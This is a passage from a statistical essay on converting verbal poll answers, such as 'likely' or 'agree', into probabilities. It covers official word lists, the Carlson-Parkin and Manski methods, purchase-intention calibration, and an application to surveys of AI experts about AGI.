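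This is encouraging for polls, because someone who normally says "likely" for a 90% chance will see "very likely" printed next to it and will probably tick that instead. An ordered list of answers should therefore produce more comparable responses than remarks from interviews or speeches, where each speaker uses the words in their own way. However, individuals are not always consistent. In other experiments, people gave different numbers for the same words within a single short session, although the task had not changed.

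The Maryland data also showed that each student's seven phrases were about equally vague on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). The same vagueness on this scale covers fewer percentage points near 0% and 100%. For example, if phrases typically vary by 0.8 in either direction, one centred on 50% covers 31% to 69%, while one centred on 90% covers only 80% to 95%. A forecaster can therefore give every word an error range of the same width in log-odds, rather than in percentage points.

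### The same word in different sentences

What people take a word to mean depends on context, including the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. Someone who hears that snow is "likely" tomorrow will probably think of a higher number in Oslo in January than in Rome. Similarly, an AI expert who has seen many predicted breakthroughs fail might mean 60% by "likely", while a more optimistic colleague means 85%. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters vary as much as other people when the context changes, even though they are trained to use fixed numbers for their phrases.

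Severity also affects how people read these words, though perhaps not much. In health studies, lay people took "rare" to mean about 14% for a mild problem and 10% for a severe one, and "common" to mean about 51% and 43%. Individuals disagreed much more, putting "rare" anywhere from 0% to 80%. The gap between experts and the public is far larger. European rules for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, so lay people's average reading of around 10% is at least a hundred times too high.

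Two phrases can also convey the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. Evidently a probability phrase can suggest what to do as well as how likely something is. An expert who ticks "unlikely" for an AI catastrophe may be reluctant to sound complacent or alarmist, and either motive could change which box she ticks without changing her probability.

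### Official word lists

Organisations that publish many forecasts have tried to solve the problem by setting official definitions. US intelligence agencies, the UK's Defence Intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, all define a set of these words, giving each one a range of probabilities.

| Word | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | IPCC |
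|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | under 33% |
| Even chance, or "about as likely as not" | 45–55% | no such entry | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | over 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | over 90% |
| Almost or virtually certain | 95–99% | over 90% | over 99% |

The lists contradict one another. An event with an 82% chance is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst in either country but only "likely" to a climate scientist. The British list also has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 72% has no word for it. The IPCC's ranges overlap, since "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, which few readers would guess.

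The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers of climate reports understand probability words as the IPCC intends. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the numbers they thought the authors had in mind. In one study, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, some participants could click on a link to the official list, while others saw the range in brackets beside the word. Their readings matched the official meaning 27% of the time when the link was available and 40% with the brackets. Participants opened the link only about one time in eight. In another of Budescu's studies, participants on average took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%.

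Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence list, whose probability ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from real intelligence reports. One was that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. A control group saw only the words. Other groups could click through to the list, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets. All participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors meant.

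The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, as a share of the total span of both. For example, if a participant reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share ten points out of a total span of nineteen, so the overlap is 53%.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
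|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the list | 39% | 64% |
| Word, with the range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The brackets worked far better than the alternatives, mainly because only about half of the participants with a link or a hover function ever used it.

The 32% and 66% measure how far readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones, not how many readers understood the words correctly. They make readers look worse than they are, because the measure penalises narrow ranges. Someone who reads "even chance" as 48–52% gets an overlap of only 40% with the official 45–55%, although her range lies entirely within it. When other researchers reanalysed the data with a measure that avoids this problem, agreement rose in every group, and the brackets still helped. For a forecaster, the second column matters more, because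 it shows how often readers' best estimates fell within the official range. In the group that saw only words, 59% did, so the official list would misplace about two in five of the readings.

A later experiment with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States tested NATO's list, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Participants read an invented intelligence assessment of whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die. The assessment gave the likelihood as a word, a range, or both. Among those who saw only the word, the median interpretation of both "likely" and "unlikely" was about 50%. Participants had read the list just beforehand, and whether it included the numbers made no significant difference to their best estimates.

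Many of these participants seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know". About 11% of those who saw only the word answered 50% with no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. When the researchers left out everyone who answered 50%, the medians for the two words fell within their official ranges. The range alone worked as well as the word and range together. Whether the assessment described the civilians as surviving or dying also made no difference.

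All these experiments tested readers who had to guess what someone else meant. In a poll, the expert chooses the word for her own belief and sees the other options, so respondents probably confuse "likely" and "unlikely" much less often than readers did in the NATO experiment. But the forecaster who converts their answers into probabilities still has to guess what they meant, as the readers did.

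### Building a word list from people's answers

We can also derive a list from what people mean by the words, instead of using an official one. Ho and colleagues did this for the climate words, sampling more than 330 Americans per word. The procedure has four steps.

1. Ask each person for the lowest, best and highest probability that they associate with each word, and discard answers in which the best value lies outside the other two.
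2. Turn each person's three values into a membership function, as in the example of the attendee who gave 55%, 70% and 90%.
3. Average the functions over all the people, word by word, and place the boundary between two neighbouring words where their average curves cross.
4. Test the list on new people by counting how many of their best estimates fall inside the ranges.

The two invented attendees illustrate the third step. The first reads "likely" as 55%, 70% and 90%, and "very likely" as 70%, 90% and 100%. Her two curves cross at 80%, where both words score 0.5. The second reads "likely" as 50%, 65% and 80%, and "very likely" as 65%, 85% and 100%, which puts her boundary at about 74%. Averaging the two people's curves puts the boundary at about 77%, so on this list a probability of 75% is "likely" and one of 80% is "very likely".

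A simpler version uses only the best estimates and puts the boundary between two words at the number given equally often as an answer for each.

The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability over 90%. Ho and colleagues found that American participants used the phrase much more broadly, with a range that began at 75% when estimated with membership functions and at 65% with the simpler method. They then tested both sets of ranges on British and Australian readers of IPCC sentences. On average, 43% of the readers' best estimates fell within the ranges from membership functions and 40% within those from the simpler method. In the British sample, 27% fell within the official ranges, even though participants had the official list on screen.

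Part of this improvement comes from the design of the new lists. They divide the scale from 0% to 100% among just four words, so "likely" has to cover 40% to 75%. That range makes sense only when there is no word for an even chance. It doesn't suit a five-answer poll, because respondents who think the chance is 45% will probably choose the middle answer.

The results for intelligence analysts also give only limited support for new lists. With eight words, a list built from the Canadians' membership functions captured 79% of the British analysts' readings, against 53% for the official US list. But the US list failed mainly on "remote chance" and "almost certain", for which its ranges are only four points wide. Without those two phrases, the US list captured 81% and the new one 79%. For the words that poll organisers are most likely to use, the US list is about as good as a list built from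 data.

An organiser with access to the respondents can convert their answers more accurately by asking each of them what they meant by "likely" and giving each person their own conversion table. This removes the largest source of error, which is that people mean different things by the same word. It is most useful for a poll that has already taken place, because anyone writing a new one could ask for the probability directly.

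### What rounding to a word costs

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, words would lose information because each one covers a range. On the US list, an expert who thinks the chance is 78% has to say "likely", and a forecaster who uses the midpoint of the range will convert this to 67.5%. If 78% is right, the conversion adds (0.78 − 0.675)², or 0.011, to the expected Brier score.

For probabilities spread evenly across a range of width w, rounding to the midpoint raises the Brier score by w²/12 on average. The range for "likely" is 0.25 wide, so rounding adds 0.0052. Over the entire US list, with forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, rounding adds about 0.0033 on average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.167 on those events without rounding, so using the words makes her score about 2% worse.

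Disagreement over a word's meaning adds a larger penalty than rounding does. If readers' numbers for a word vary around the right value with a standard deviation s, the expected penalty is s². Wintle and colleagues found a standard deviation of 13 points for "likely", which gives a penalty of 0.017, about three times the rounding penalty for that word. The 21 points for "unlikely" give 0.043, about eight times the rounding penalty.

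The Brier score understates the loss when the probabilities are very small. Two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 can both tick "very unlikely". Confusing the two probabilities adds only about 0.01 to the score, but a government that multiplies the probability by the damage would get answers that differ by a factor of 1,000. No set of five ordinary words is precise enough for this kind of question.

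### Converting a whole poll

The evidence above gives four conversion tables. One uses the midpoints of the official US ranges, and another uses the midpoints of the IPCC ranges, with each IPCC range ending where the next one begins. The other two use the averages from the British and Canadian analysts. All four treat the middle answer as 50%.

| Source of the values | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Very likely |
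|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC list | 5% | 21.5% | 78% | 95% |
| US intelligence list | 12.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| British analysts | 18% | 28% | 74% | 83% |
| Canadian analysts | 25.5% | 36.5% | 73% | 86% |

Suppose the invented workshop had used probability words, and three of the 20 attendees had ticked "very likely", eight "likely", four the middle answer, three "unlikely" and two "very unlikely". The average converted probability would be 56% with the US list, 58% with the British values, 59% with the IPCC list and 60% with the Canadian values. The choice of table hardly matters here because the answers lie on both sides of 50%. A table with more extreme values raises the high answers and lowers the low ones, and these changes nearly cancel.

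Errors in the numbers assigned to these words don't cancel when most respondents are on the same side. The best-known case in AI is a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence.

The 76% combines "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which may be twenty points apart, and the average also depends on how the other 24% answered. If the 24% all chose the middle answer or higher, the average is lowest when all of the 76% chose "very unlikely" and all of the 24% chose the middle answer. It is highest when the 76% chose "unlikely" and the 24% chose "very likely". The third column of the next table shows a case in between, where the 76% split equally between their two answers and the 24% split equally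 among the middle answer, "likely" and "very likely".

| Source of the values | Lowest average | An even division | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC list | 16% | 28% | 39% |
| US intelligence list | 22% | 34% | 46% |
| British analysts | 26% | 34% | 41% |
| Canadian analysts | 31% | 40% | 48% |

The average converted probability that scaling would be enough could therefore be from 16% to 48%. Even with a fixed division of answers, the result ranges from 28% to 40% depending on the table. Subtracting 76% from 100% gives 24%, but that is a share of respondents, so it falls within the 16% to 48% range only by coincidence. The answers could also be combined by taking the median instead of the average. The median respondent ticked either "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which these tables convert to between 5% and 37%.

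The number of people behind the 76% is also uncertain. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and AAAI states that just over 55% chose the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. If the AGI questions attracted similar shares, the 76% is based on about 150 to 260 people, not 475. With 150 people, even a random sample could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction by chance. But moving 7% of the respondents from "unlikely" to "likely" would raise the average by only about three points, so the meaning of the words is a bigger problem than the number of respondents.

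The question also covers a narrower event than the arrival of AGI. It asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. A respondent could think AGI almost certain by 2040, expect it to need one new idea, and tick "very unlikely" without contradicting herself. If scaling yields AGI then AGI has arrived, so a person's probability that scaling will yield AGI can't be higher than her probability that AGI will arrive. The converted figure is therefore at best a minimum for the chance that AGI ever arrives. "Current" also refers to the methods of early 2025 at the latest, since AAAI published the results that March, so a forecaster can't apply the figure to the methods that companies are scaling up now.

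## Calculating probabilities from agreement answers

No intelligence agency or climate panel has published an official probability for "agree", so anyone converting agreement answers has to find out, or assume, how likely an expert must think a statement is to be true before she agrees with it. Forecasters can do this in four ways, and the choice greatly changes the result, even for the twenty answers in the invented workshop poll.

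### Assigning a number to each answer

The simplest method is a conversion table. Suppose the forecaster chooses 95% for "strongly agree", 75% for "agree", 50% for "neither", 25% for "disagree" and 5% for "strongly disagree". Three, eight, four, three and two attendees gave these answers, respectively, so the average probability is (3×95 + 8×75 + 4×50 + 3×25 + 2×5)/20, or 58.5%.

These values suit people who agree only with things they consider probable. If the attendees agree more readily, values of 80%, 45%, 25%, 10% and 2% may be closer to what they believe, and the average falls to 36.7%. More than half of this 22-point drop comes from the eight people who ticked plain "agree". The second agreement table has a lower value than the first for every answer, so all the differences lower the average, whereas the differences between the tables for probability words nearly cancelled.

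Marketing firms routinely use such tables. Hoover's *How do we transform responses (1-5) into probabilities (0-100%)?* gives the default values in Enginius, a marketing program that estimates how many people will buy a product from their answers on a five-point scale. The three lowest answers count as 0%, the fourth as 20% and the top one as 50%. Hoover explains that people often overestimate how certain they are to buy, and that even "definitely will buy" rarely deserves more than 65%. With these values, the workshop's average would be 15.5%. The defaults describe shoppers, so this figure is not a forecast of AI progress, but a table built for one kind of question can evidently be far off for another.

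A forecaster with no data could ask other people to supply the values. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a procedure for written forecasts in which several readers state the probability they think a document conveys, setting aside their own beliefs about the event. Other people, who see neither the document nor the readers' numbers, research whether the event happened. Readers of the workshop poll could do the first step in an afternoon, and the spread of their answers would give some idea of how uncertain the table is, though they would still be guessing what the attendees meant.

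### Bounds that assume very little

The forecaster can assign each answer a range of probabilities instead of a single number, then calculate the lowest and highest averages those ranges allow. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, developed this approach for surveys that ask people what they expect to do. He assumed the best case, in which each person knows the true chance that she will do something and answers "yes" if it is above 50%. If everyone has a 51% chance of having a child, everyone should answer "yes", yet only about 51% will have one. Manski showed that such gaps, which researchers had treated as failures of prediction, would occur even if people knew their true chances.

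In the best case, at least 50% of those who answer "yes" when asked if they expect to do something will do it, and at most 50% of those who answer "no" will. If a share S answers "yes", the overall rate must lie between S/2 and S/2 + 50%. This range is 50 percentage points wide however many people answer. Manski notes that the same reasoning applies to predictions of events outside a person's control, such as whether unemployment will rise.

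The workshop form also had a middle answer, "neither". Suppose "agree" means at least 50%, "disagree" means at most 50%, and "neither" could mean any probability. The lowest possible average is still 27.5%, as it was when everyone shared a 50% cutoff, but the highest rises from 77.5% to 87.5% because the four people who chose "neither" could now believe 100%. The forecaster can narrow this range by giving the strong answers their own cutoffs. If "strongly agree" means at least 85%, "agree" 50–85%, "disagree" 15–50% and "strongly disagree" at most 15%, the average lies between 35% and 78%. The four "neither" answers account for 20 points of that 43-point range.

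Even these loose assumptions can fail. Manski tested his bounds on a survey of Americans who had finished high school in 1972. In autumn 1973 they said what they expected to be doing the following October, and a year later they reported what they were doing. Among men who expected to be working, 80% were, as were 42% of those who had not expected to be, so both results fell within the bounds. But of the 1,929 men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses, only 16% were, when the bound requires at least half. The bound also failed in a national fertility survey, where 41% of the women who said they intended to have their next child within two years did so.

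An unexpected event that changed many people's plans at once could explain this, but Manski could not think of an obvious one for the students. People may also say "yes" to things they consider less than 50% likely, or overrate their chances. If people at the workshop used "agree" in the same way as that kind of "yes", the boundary between "agree" and "disagree" would be lower. With a boundary of 25%, for example, the average could be anywhere from about 14% to 81%. Manski similarly thinks a US census question with the answers "yes", "no" and "uncertain" is hard to interpret unless researchers know where each person's cutoffs lie.

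### Fitting a curve between two thresholds

Economists have long converted worded answers about inflation into numbers, using a method that Carlson and Parkin published in 1975. Henzel and Wollmershäuser explain the method in *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method* (2005) and apply it to the Ifo World Economic Survey, which asked about 1,100 experts in 90 countries whether inflation in their country would be higher, about the same or lower in six months. The method assumes that the experts' expectations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that all experts share two thresholds, a and b. An expert answers "higher" if she expects a rise above b, "lower" if she expects a change below a, and "about the same" otherwise.

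The shares of "higher" and "lower" answers then show where the two thresholds sit on the curve. Write z(s) for the point on a standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share s of the curve to its left. If U is the share answering "higher" and D the share answering "lower", the average expected change is

(b × z(D) − a × z(1−U)) / (z(D) − z(1−U)).

In Henzel and Wollmershäuser's example, 40% of experts answer "higher", 10% answer "lower", and the thresholds are 0.2 percentage points above and below zero. Since z(0.1) is −1.28 and z(0.6) is 0.25, they expect inflation to rise by 0.13 points on average.

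The same idea works for an agreement poll if the experts' log-odds follow a normal curve. Log-odds suit a normal curve because they can take any value, whereas probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. Suppose an attendee ticks "agree" or higher when her probability is at least 50%, and "strongly agree" when it is at least 85%. The calculation then takes four steps.

1. Convert the thresholds to log-odds. For 50% this is 0, and for 85% it is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73.
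2. Find where the thresholds sit on the curve. Since 55% of attendees are above the lower one and 15% above the upper one, they sit at z(0.45) = −0.13 and z(0.85) = 1.04.
3. Divide the distance between the thresholds in log-odds by the distance on the curve. This gives a standard deviation of 1.73/1.16, or 1.49.
4. The middle of the curve lies 0.13 standard deviations above the lower threshold, at log-odds of 0.19. Converted back, the median attendee believes 55%.

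With thresholds of 30% and 70%, the same steps give a median of 34%. In both cases, the median is close to the lower threshold, the one for "agree", because about half the attendees agreed. If exactly half had agreed, the median would equal that threshold, whatever the upper threshold was. When a poll is this evenly divided, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold the forecaster assumes for "agree".

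We can't tell from the answers which pair of thresholds is right. With the first pair, the model puts the boundary between "neither" and "disagree" at 31% and the one between "disagree" and "strongly disagree" at 15%. With the second pair, it puts them at 16% and 7%. Both are believable ways to use a five-point scale. The shape of the curve hardly matters. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one, which has thicker tails, changes neither median by more than about one point. *A critical re-examination of the Carlson–Parkin method* (Lolić and Sorić, 2018) reports a similar result for inflation. It compared 2,688 versions of the method and found that the choice of distribution brought only minor gains in accuracy, while the method's other assumptions mattered more.

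### How economists find the thresholds

Carlson and Parkin estimated their thresholds by assuming that the thresholds were symmetric and that experts are right on average over the years, then choosing the value that made the average expected change in inflation equal the average actual change. Henzel and Wollmershäuser tried this on quarterly data from 1991 to 2004. It gave a sensible threshold of 0.27 percentage points for Germany, but negative thresholds for France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which would put the cutoff for answering "higher" below the cutoff for answering "lower". American experts had kept predicting rises in the early 1990s while inflation fell, so the method could make them right on average only by treating their predicted rises as falls and their predicted falls as rises.

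The formula can fail with small panels, because if nobody chooses one of the answers, the curve has to stretch to infinity. In July 1996, all 16 Italian respondents expected inflation to fall, so Henzel and Wollmershäuser moved a small fraction of a respondent into each empty category. Even then, the threshold for Italy was 0.65 with that quarter included and −8.19 without it. A workshop in which no one ticks "strongly agree" would need a similar adjustment, and the converted probability would depend heavily on the forecaster's choice of adjustment.

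A forecaster using an AI poll can't assume that experts are right on average, because there is no record of yearly outcomes to compare their answers with. But the forecaster can ask the experts for their thresholds. Henzel and Wollmershäuser did so in July 2004, when 437 experts told them the current inflation rate in their country and how far it would have to rise or fall before they would mark "higher" or "lower". After removing incomplete and inconsistent answers and an extreme case, Zimbabwe, they had 285 responses. About 60% of the experts gave symmetric thresholds. The thresholds widened as inflation rose, with the threshold for "higher" going from about 0.3 percentage points at zero inflation to about 0.6 at 2%. Still, the inflation rate explained only 32–39% of the variation in the thresholds, so experts facing the same rate often had different thresholds.

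Seventy-two of the 437 experts gave both thresholds on the same side of the current rate, or the same number for everything, so asking for thresholds evidently confuses some people. An organiser who can ask an AI expert for her agreement threshold could ask for her probability instead. Asking for thresholds is more useful after the event, when attendees have already answered on an agreement scale and may not want to revisit the subject itself.

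Two studies compared converted figures with the numbers that respondents gave directly. Breitung and Schmeling (2011), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, studied forecasters who had predicted the stock market both in words and in numbers. The figures converted from words had a surprisingly weak correlation with the same people's numbers. They attribute this to thresholds that are asymmetric and shift over time, and think that differences between forecasters played only a minor part. Lahiri and Zhao (2015), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, found stronger signs of differences between people in the University of Michigan's survey of American households, along with evidence against constant and symmetric thresholds. Their results improved when they stopped assuming that people are right on average and let the calibration change over time, and the converted series then followed the households'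 own numerical expectations well.

AI polls usually lack those numerical answers. There is also little reason to expect experts' thresholds for agreeing to stay the same when the subject is AI. An expert who agreed in 2022 that AGI was coming within 50 years may have been taking a bold position, but by 2026 the same answer might seem cautious to her.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

The fourth method, calibration, estimates the probability for each agreement answer from people who also gave probabilities, or who were asked about events that have already happened. Marketing researchers have the longest experience of this. Companies ask consumers whether they "definitely will buy", "probably will buy", "may or may not buy", "probably will not buy" or "definitely will not buy" a product, and within months researchers can find out who bought it. In a study cited in *Consumers’ Purchase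 Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012), 70–90% of market research clients said that they regularly measured purchase intentions.

Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, compared households' buying intentions with the probabilities the same households gave. In July 1964 the US Census Bureau asked a sample of households about their plans to buy a car. A few days later, interviewers returned with a card of eleven answers running from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". They came back in January 1965 to ask what the households had bought.

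| Intention to buy a car within six months | Households | Average stated probability of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | 14 | 66% |
| Probable | 14 | 48% |
| Maybe | 9 | 34% |
| Don't know | 19 | 23% |
| None | 391 | 7.5% |

This conversion table is based on measurements, though its top three rows rest on very few households. Even people with definite intentions gave themselves only a two-in-three chance of buying on average. Weighting each row by its number of households gives an average probability of about 12%, and households with no intention to buy contribute more than half of that.

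Only 6% of households definitely or probably intended to buy a car, but 17% bought one, even though strikes in the car industry had cut supply that autumn. In the tournament survey, by contrast, the share agreeing about AGI was far above the probabilities people gave, so a forecaster can't correct a share by always moving it in the same direction. When nearly everyone says "no", their small unstated chances can add up to more than the share who say "yes".

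Juster had suspected that intentions are essentially "probability statements in disguise", and the purchase data support this. Stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying as intentions did, and intentions added nothing once his analysis included the probabilities. The gain came mainly from people who had said "no" or "don't know". Of 300 households with no intention to buy, 180 gave a zero probability for all three periods (six, 12 and 24 months), and they bought eight cars. The other 120 bought 24 cars. Everyone who had answered "don't know" to the intentions question could give a probability. This ought to reassure organisers who worry that experts will refuse to do so.

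Later researchers looked for a formula to replace the table. In 1979, Morrison treated a stated intention as an unreliable measure of a person's true intention, which could itself change before the purchase. Because the measure is unreliable, the best estimate of the true intention lies between the stated answer and the group's average. For example, if the stated answer gets half the weight, someone who answers 80% in a group that averages 20% has an estimated true intention of 50%. The model then adjusts for events that affect everyone.

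Kalwani and Silk (1982) re-analysed several sets of purchase data with Morrison's model in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*. For durable goods such as cars, the probability of buying rose linearly with stated intention. For branded packaged goods, the relationship had a threshold, so fitting it required a line with a bend. The systematic errors also seemed to differ between the two kinds of product. Since the right correction seems to vary even among consumer products, one taken from consumer surveys is unlikely to suit experts' views on automated research.

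Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, give three reasons why purchases differ from stated intentions. People misreport their intentions, their circumstances change, and even an unchanged, honestly reported intention may not lead to a purchase, perhaps because the product is out of stock. Their model accounts for all three, but to predict purchases from intentions alone, it needs a calibration sample, an earlier group whose intentions and purchases are both known. The chance that someone who gave a certain answer will buy is then the fraction of people in the sample with that answer who bought.

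Calibration samples can mislead, because asking people about a purchase may change what they do. The consumer researcher Pierre Chandon writes in a MarketingProfs article that intentions and purchases were 58% more strongly correlated among people who had been surveyed than among similar people who hadn't. A company that calibrates on the people it surveyed will therefore overestimate how well intentions predict everyone else's purchases. This matters less for polls of AI experts, because answering a poll can't bring about AGI. It matters more if the same experts later vote on whether AGI has arrived, as members of the LEAP panel may.

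### Why AI polls have nothing similar

Marketers can observe hundreds of separate purchases for one question, but a poll about AI research in 2030 has a single outcome, shared by all 20 attendees. Manski describes this problem for his own tests. If one event decides the outcome for everyone, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, so researchers can't tell from it whether people judged the chance well. The outcome may also be decades away, by which time the experts and the wording will have changed.

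A panel could get around this by rating many short-term statements. Suppose it rated 40 statements about the coming year on the usual scale, and the event occurred in 55% of the cases in which someone ticked plain "agree". A forecaster could then use 55% for "agree" on similar questions. This is how often events happen when experts agree that they will, which may differ from how likely the experts think they are. Overconfident experts might think such events 75% likely and be right 55% of the time. If the forecaster used their stated probabilities instead, "agree" would become 75% and would need a separate correction for overconfidence. The 55% already includes that correction, so the forecaster shouldn't apply it again. It is also doubtful whether values from one-year questions would apply to questions about 2030 or 2070, on which experts get no feedback.

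The other method requires no waiting, because organisers could ask the same people an agreement question and a probability question about the same event. The survey that followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament nearly did this, and its published percentages allow a rough estimate of the agreement threshold.

### The threshold in the tournament survey

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the shares and medians, but not the threshold probability above which people agreed. The estimate here is a new calculation from their figures, and it assumes that in each group, everyone who agreed gave a higher probability than everyone who didn't. Among experts, 61% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only half gave a probability above the median of 25%, so their threshold must lie below 25%. Among superforecasters, 38% agreed. That is fewer than the half who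 were above their median of 13% but more than the 26% who gave at least 50%, so their threshold must lie between 13% and 50%.

The threshold model can give single estimates. The experts' median of 25% puts the middle of their curve at log-odds of −1.10. Since 36% of them gave 50% or more, log-odds of 0 is 0.36 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is 3.06. The threshold with 61% of the curve above it is 0.28 standard deviations below the middle, at log-odds of −1.95, or a probability of 12%. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 27%.

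If the workshop attendees agreed as readily as the experts' 12% suggests, their median would be about 14–17%, far lower than either earlier pair of thresholds implied. The superforecasters' 27% gives about 31–35%, close to the result from the 30% and 70% thresholds. The ranges cover standard deviations from 1.5 to 3, because the survey has no separate figure for "strongly agree".

The 12% estimate is fragile. It would have been about 7% if four more of the 59 experts had agreed, and about 19% if four fewer had. The answers could also have arisen without any expert agreeing with a statement she thought only 12% likely. As discussed earlier, the two items may not be comparable, mainly because only the probability question defined AGI. Some experts may have answered carelessly, which would break the assumed order. Others may agree with whatever they read. If one expert in ten did so, the estimated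 threshold for the rest would rise to about 17%.

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, early in the survey period, is a weaker explanation. It may have changed people's views, but it should have affected both answers if each person gave them in one sitting.

The definition could account for nearly all of it. The tournament forecasts of when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists may be closer to what participants had in mind when they read the undefined term. Among those who later took the survey, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 21% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, and the median expert gave 45.5% and 86%. Linear interpolation gives roughly 45% for superforecasters and 63% for experts by the end of 2072, when the agreement item's 50-year period ends. Fewer than half of superforecasters (38%) agreed, so their threshold for agreeing would be above 45%, and more than half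 of experts (61%) agreed, so theirs would be below 63%. A threshold of 50% would fit both groups.

Few experts answered the Bostrom question, so this is only a possibility. But it gives one threshold for both groups, whereas the first calculation requires experts to agree at much lower probabilities than superforecasters, for no obvious reason. The students who rated 20 everyday claims also seldom agreed with claims they thought less than 50% likely, although their form discouraged low answers. A threshold near 12% is therefore better used as an extreme case than as a standard value for AI experts.

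### Choosing a method and reporting a range

If the experts can still be reached, the forecaster should ask them for their probabilities instead of calculating them from the agreement answers. If only some reply, their agreement answers and probabilities can be used together to convert the others' answers, provided those who reply use the scale in the same way as those who don't. Before using results from another group, the forecaster should check that the group answered a similar statement with a similar definition and deadline.

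When there are no paired answers, the threshold model is more useful than a conversion table. It needs two assumptions instead of five, and anyone who disputes them can substitute other thresholds and see what changes. The model needs some respondents in each of the two agreeing boxes, and it works poorly when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If a write-up gives only the total share agreeing, without separating the strong answers, readers can calculate the bounds but little else. Conversion tables are best kept for quick checks and for polls too small or lopsided for the model to work.

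In every case the forecaster should run the calculation with at least two sets of thresholds and publish each result beside its assumption. The margin of error that usually accompanies a poll covers only the chance of having asked different people, so it would leave out the largest source of uncertainty. For the invented workshop, the result could read:

Eleven of 20 attendees agreed. If people choose "agree" when they think a statement is at least 50% likely to be true and "strongly agree" when they think it is at least 85% likely, the median attendee's probability is about 55%. If those thresholds are 30% and 70%, it is about 34%. If attendees agree as readily as experts do on one reading of the 2022–23 tournament survey, it is about 15%.

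A forecaster who has to choose could reasonably work with 34–55% and treat 15% as the unlikely low end. The workshop statement describes its event more fully than the tournament survey, which left "AGI" undefined, so respondents are less likely to have agreed because they had a looser event in mind. But some may still have agreed out of politeness or haste, which is a reason to favor the lower half of the 34–55% range.

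## Correcting for a small and selected panel

The 34–55% range for the invented workshop describes what its 20 attendees may think, but a forecaster usually cares about some larger group. The attendees can differ from that group by chance, because of how the invitation list was drawn up, or because some of the people invited may have stayed at home or left the form blank. These errors are worth estimating separately, because asking more people reliably reduces only the error from chance.

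For the calculations below, the larger group is 2,000 researchers who work on AI research and development, and the organisers invited 40 of them.

### Chance

Suppose the organisers had picked their 20 attendees by lottery from the 2,000. Eleven agreed, but another draw might have produced eight or fourteen. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives the range of shares in the larger group that fit the result reasonably well. It contains every share p that satisfies

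|0.55 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/20).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the group it came from. About 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the group's share. If 34% of the 2,000 researchers agree, the standard error is 10.6 points, and 1.96 standard errors above 34% is about 55%, the share who agreed in the poll. If 74% agree, 1.96 standard errors below 74% is also about 55%. The 95% interval for 11 of 20 is therefore 34% to 74%, so the poll can't show whether most of the researchers agree.

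Textbooks often put the observed 55% under the square root instead, which gives 33% to 77%. That shortcut fails for small, lopsided polls. If none of the 20 had agreed, it would give 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 16%.

The interval is for a share of people, so its ends must be converted too. With thresholds of 50% and 85%, and the same spread of opinion as before, shares of 34% and 74% become medians of 35% and 72%. With thresholds of 30% and 70%, they become 19% and 52%. Because the panel is so small, the interval for the median is 33 to 37 points wide, depending on the thresholds. That is wider than the 21-point difference between the results for the two pairs of thresholds, but slightly narrower than the gap between 55% and the extreme case of 15%. With four times as many attendees, the interval for the share would be about half as wide (44% to 65% for 44 of 80).

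### People who did not answer

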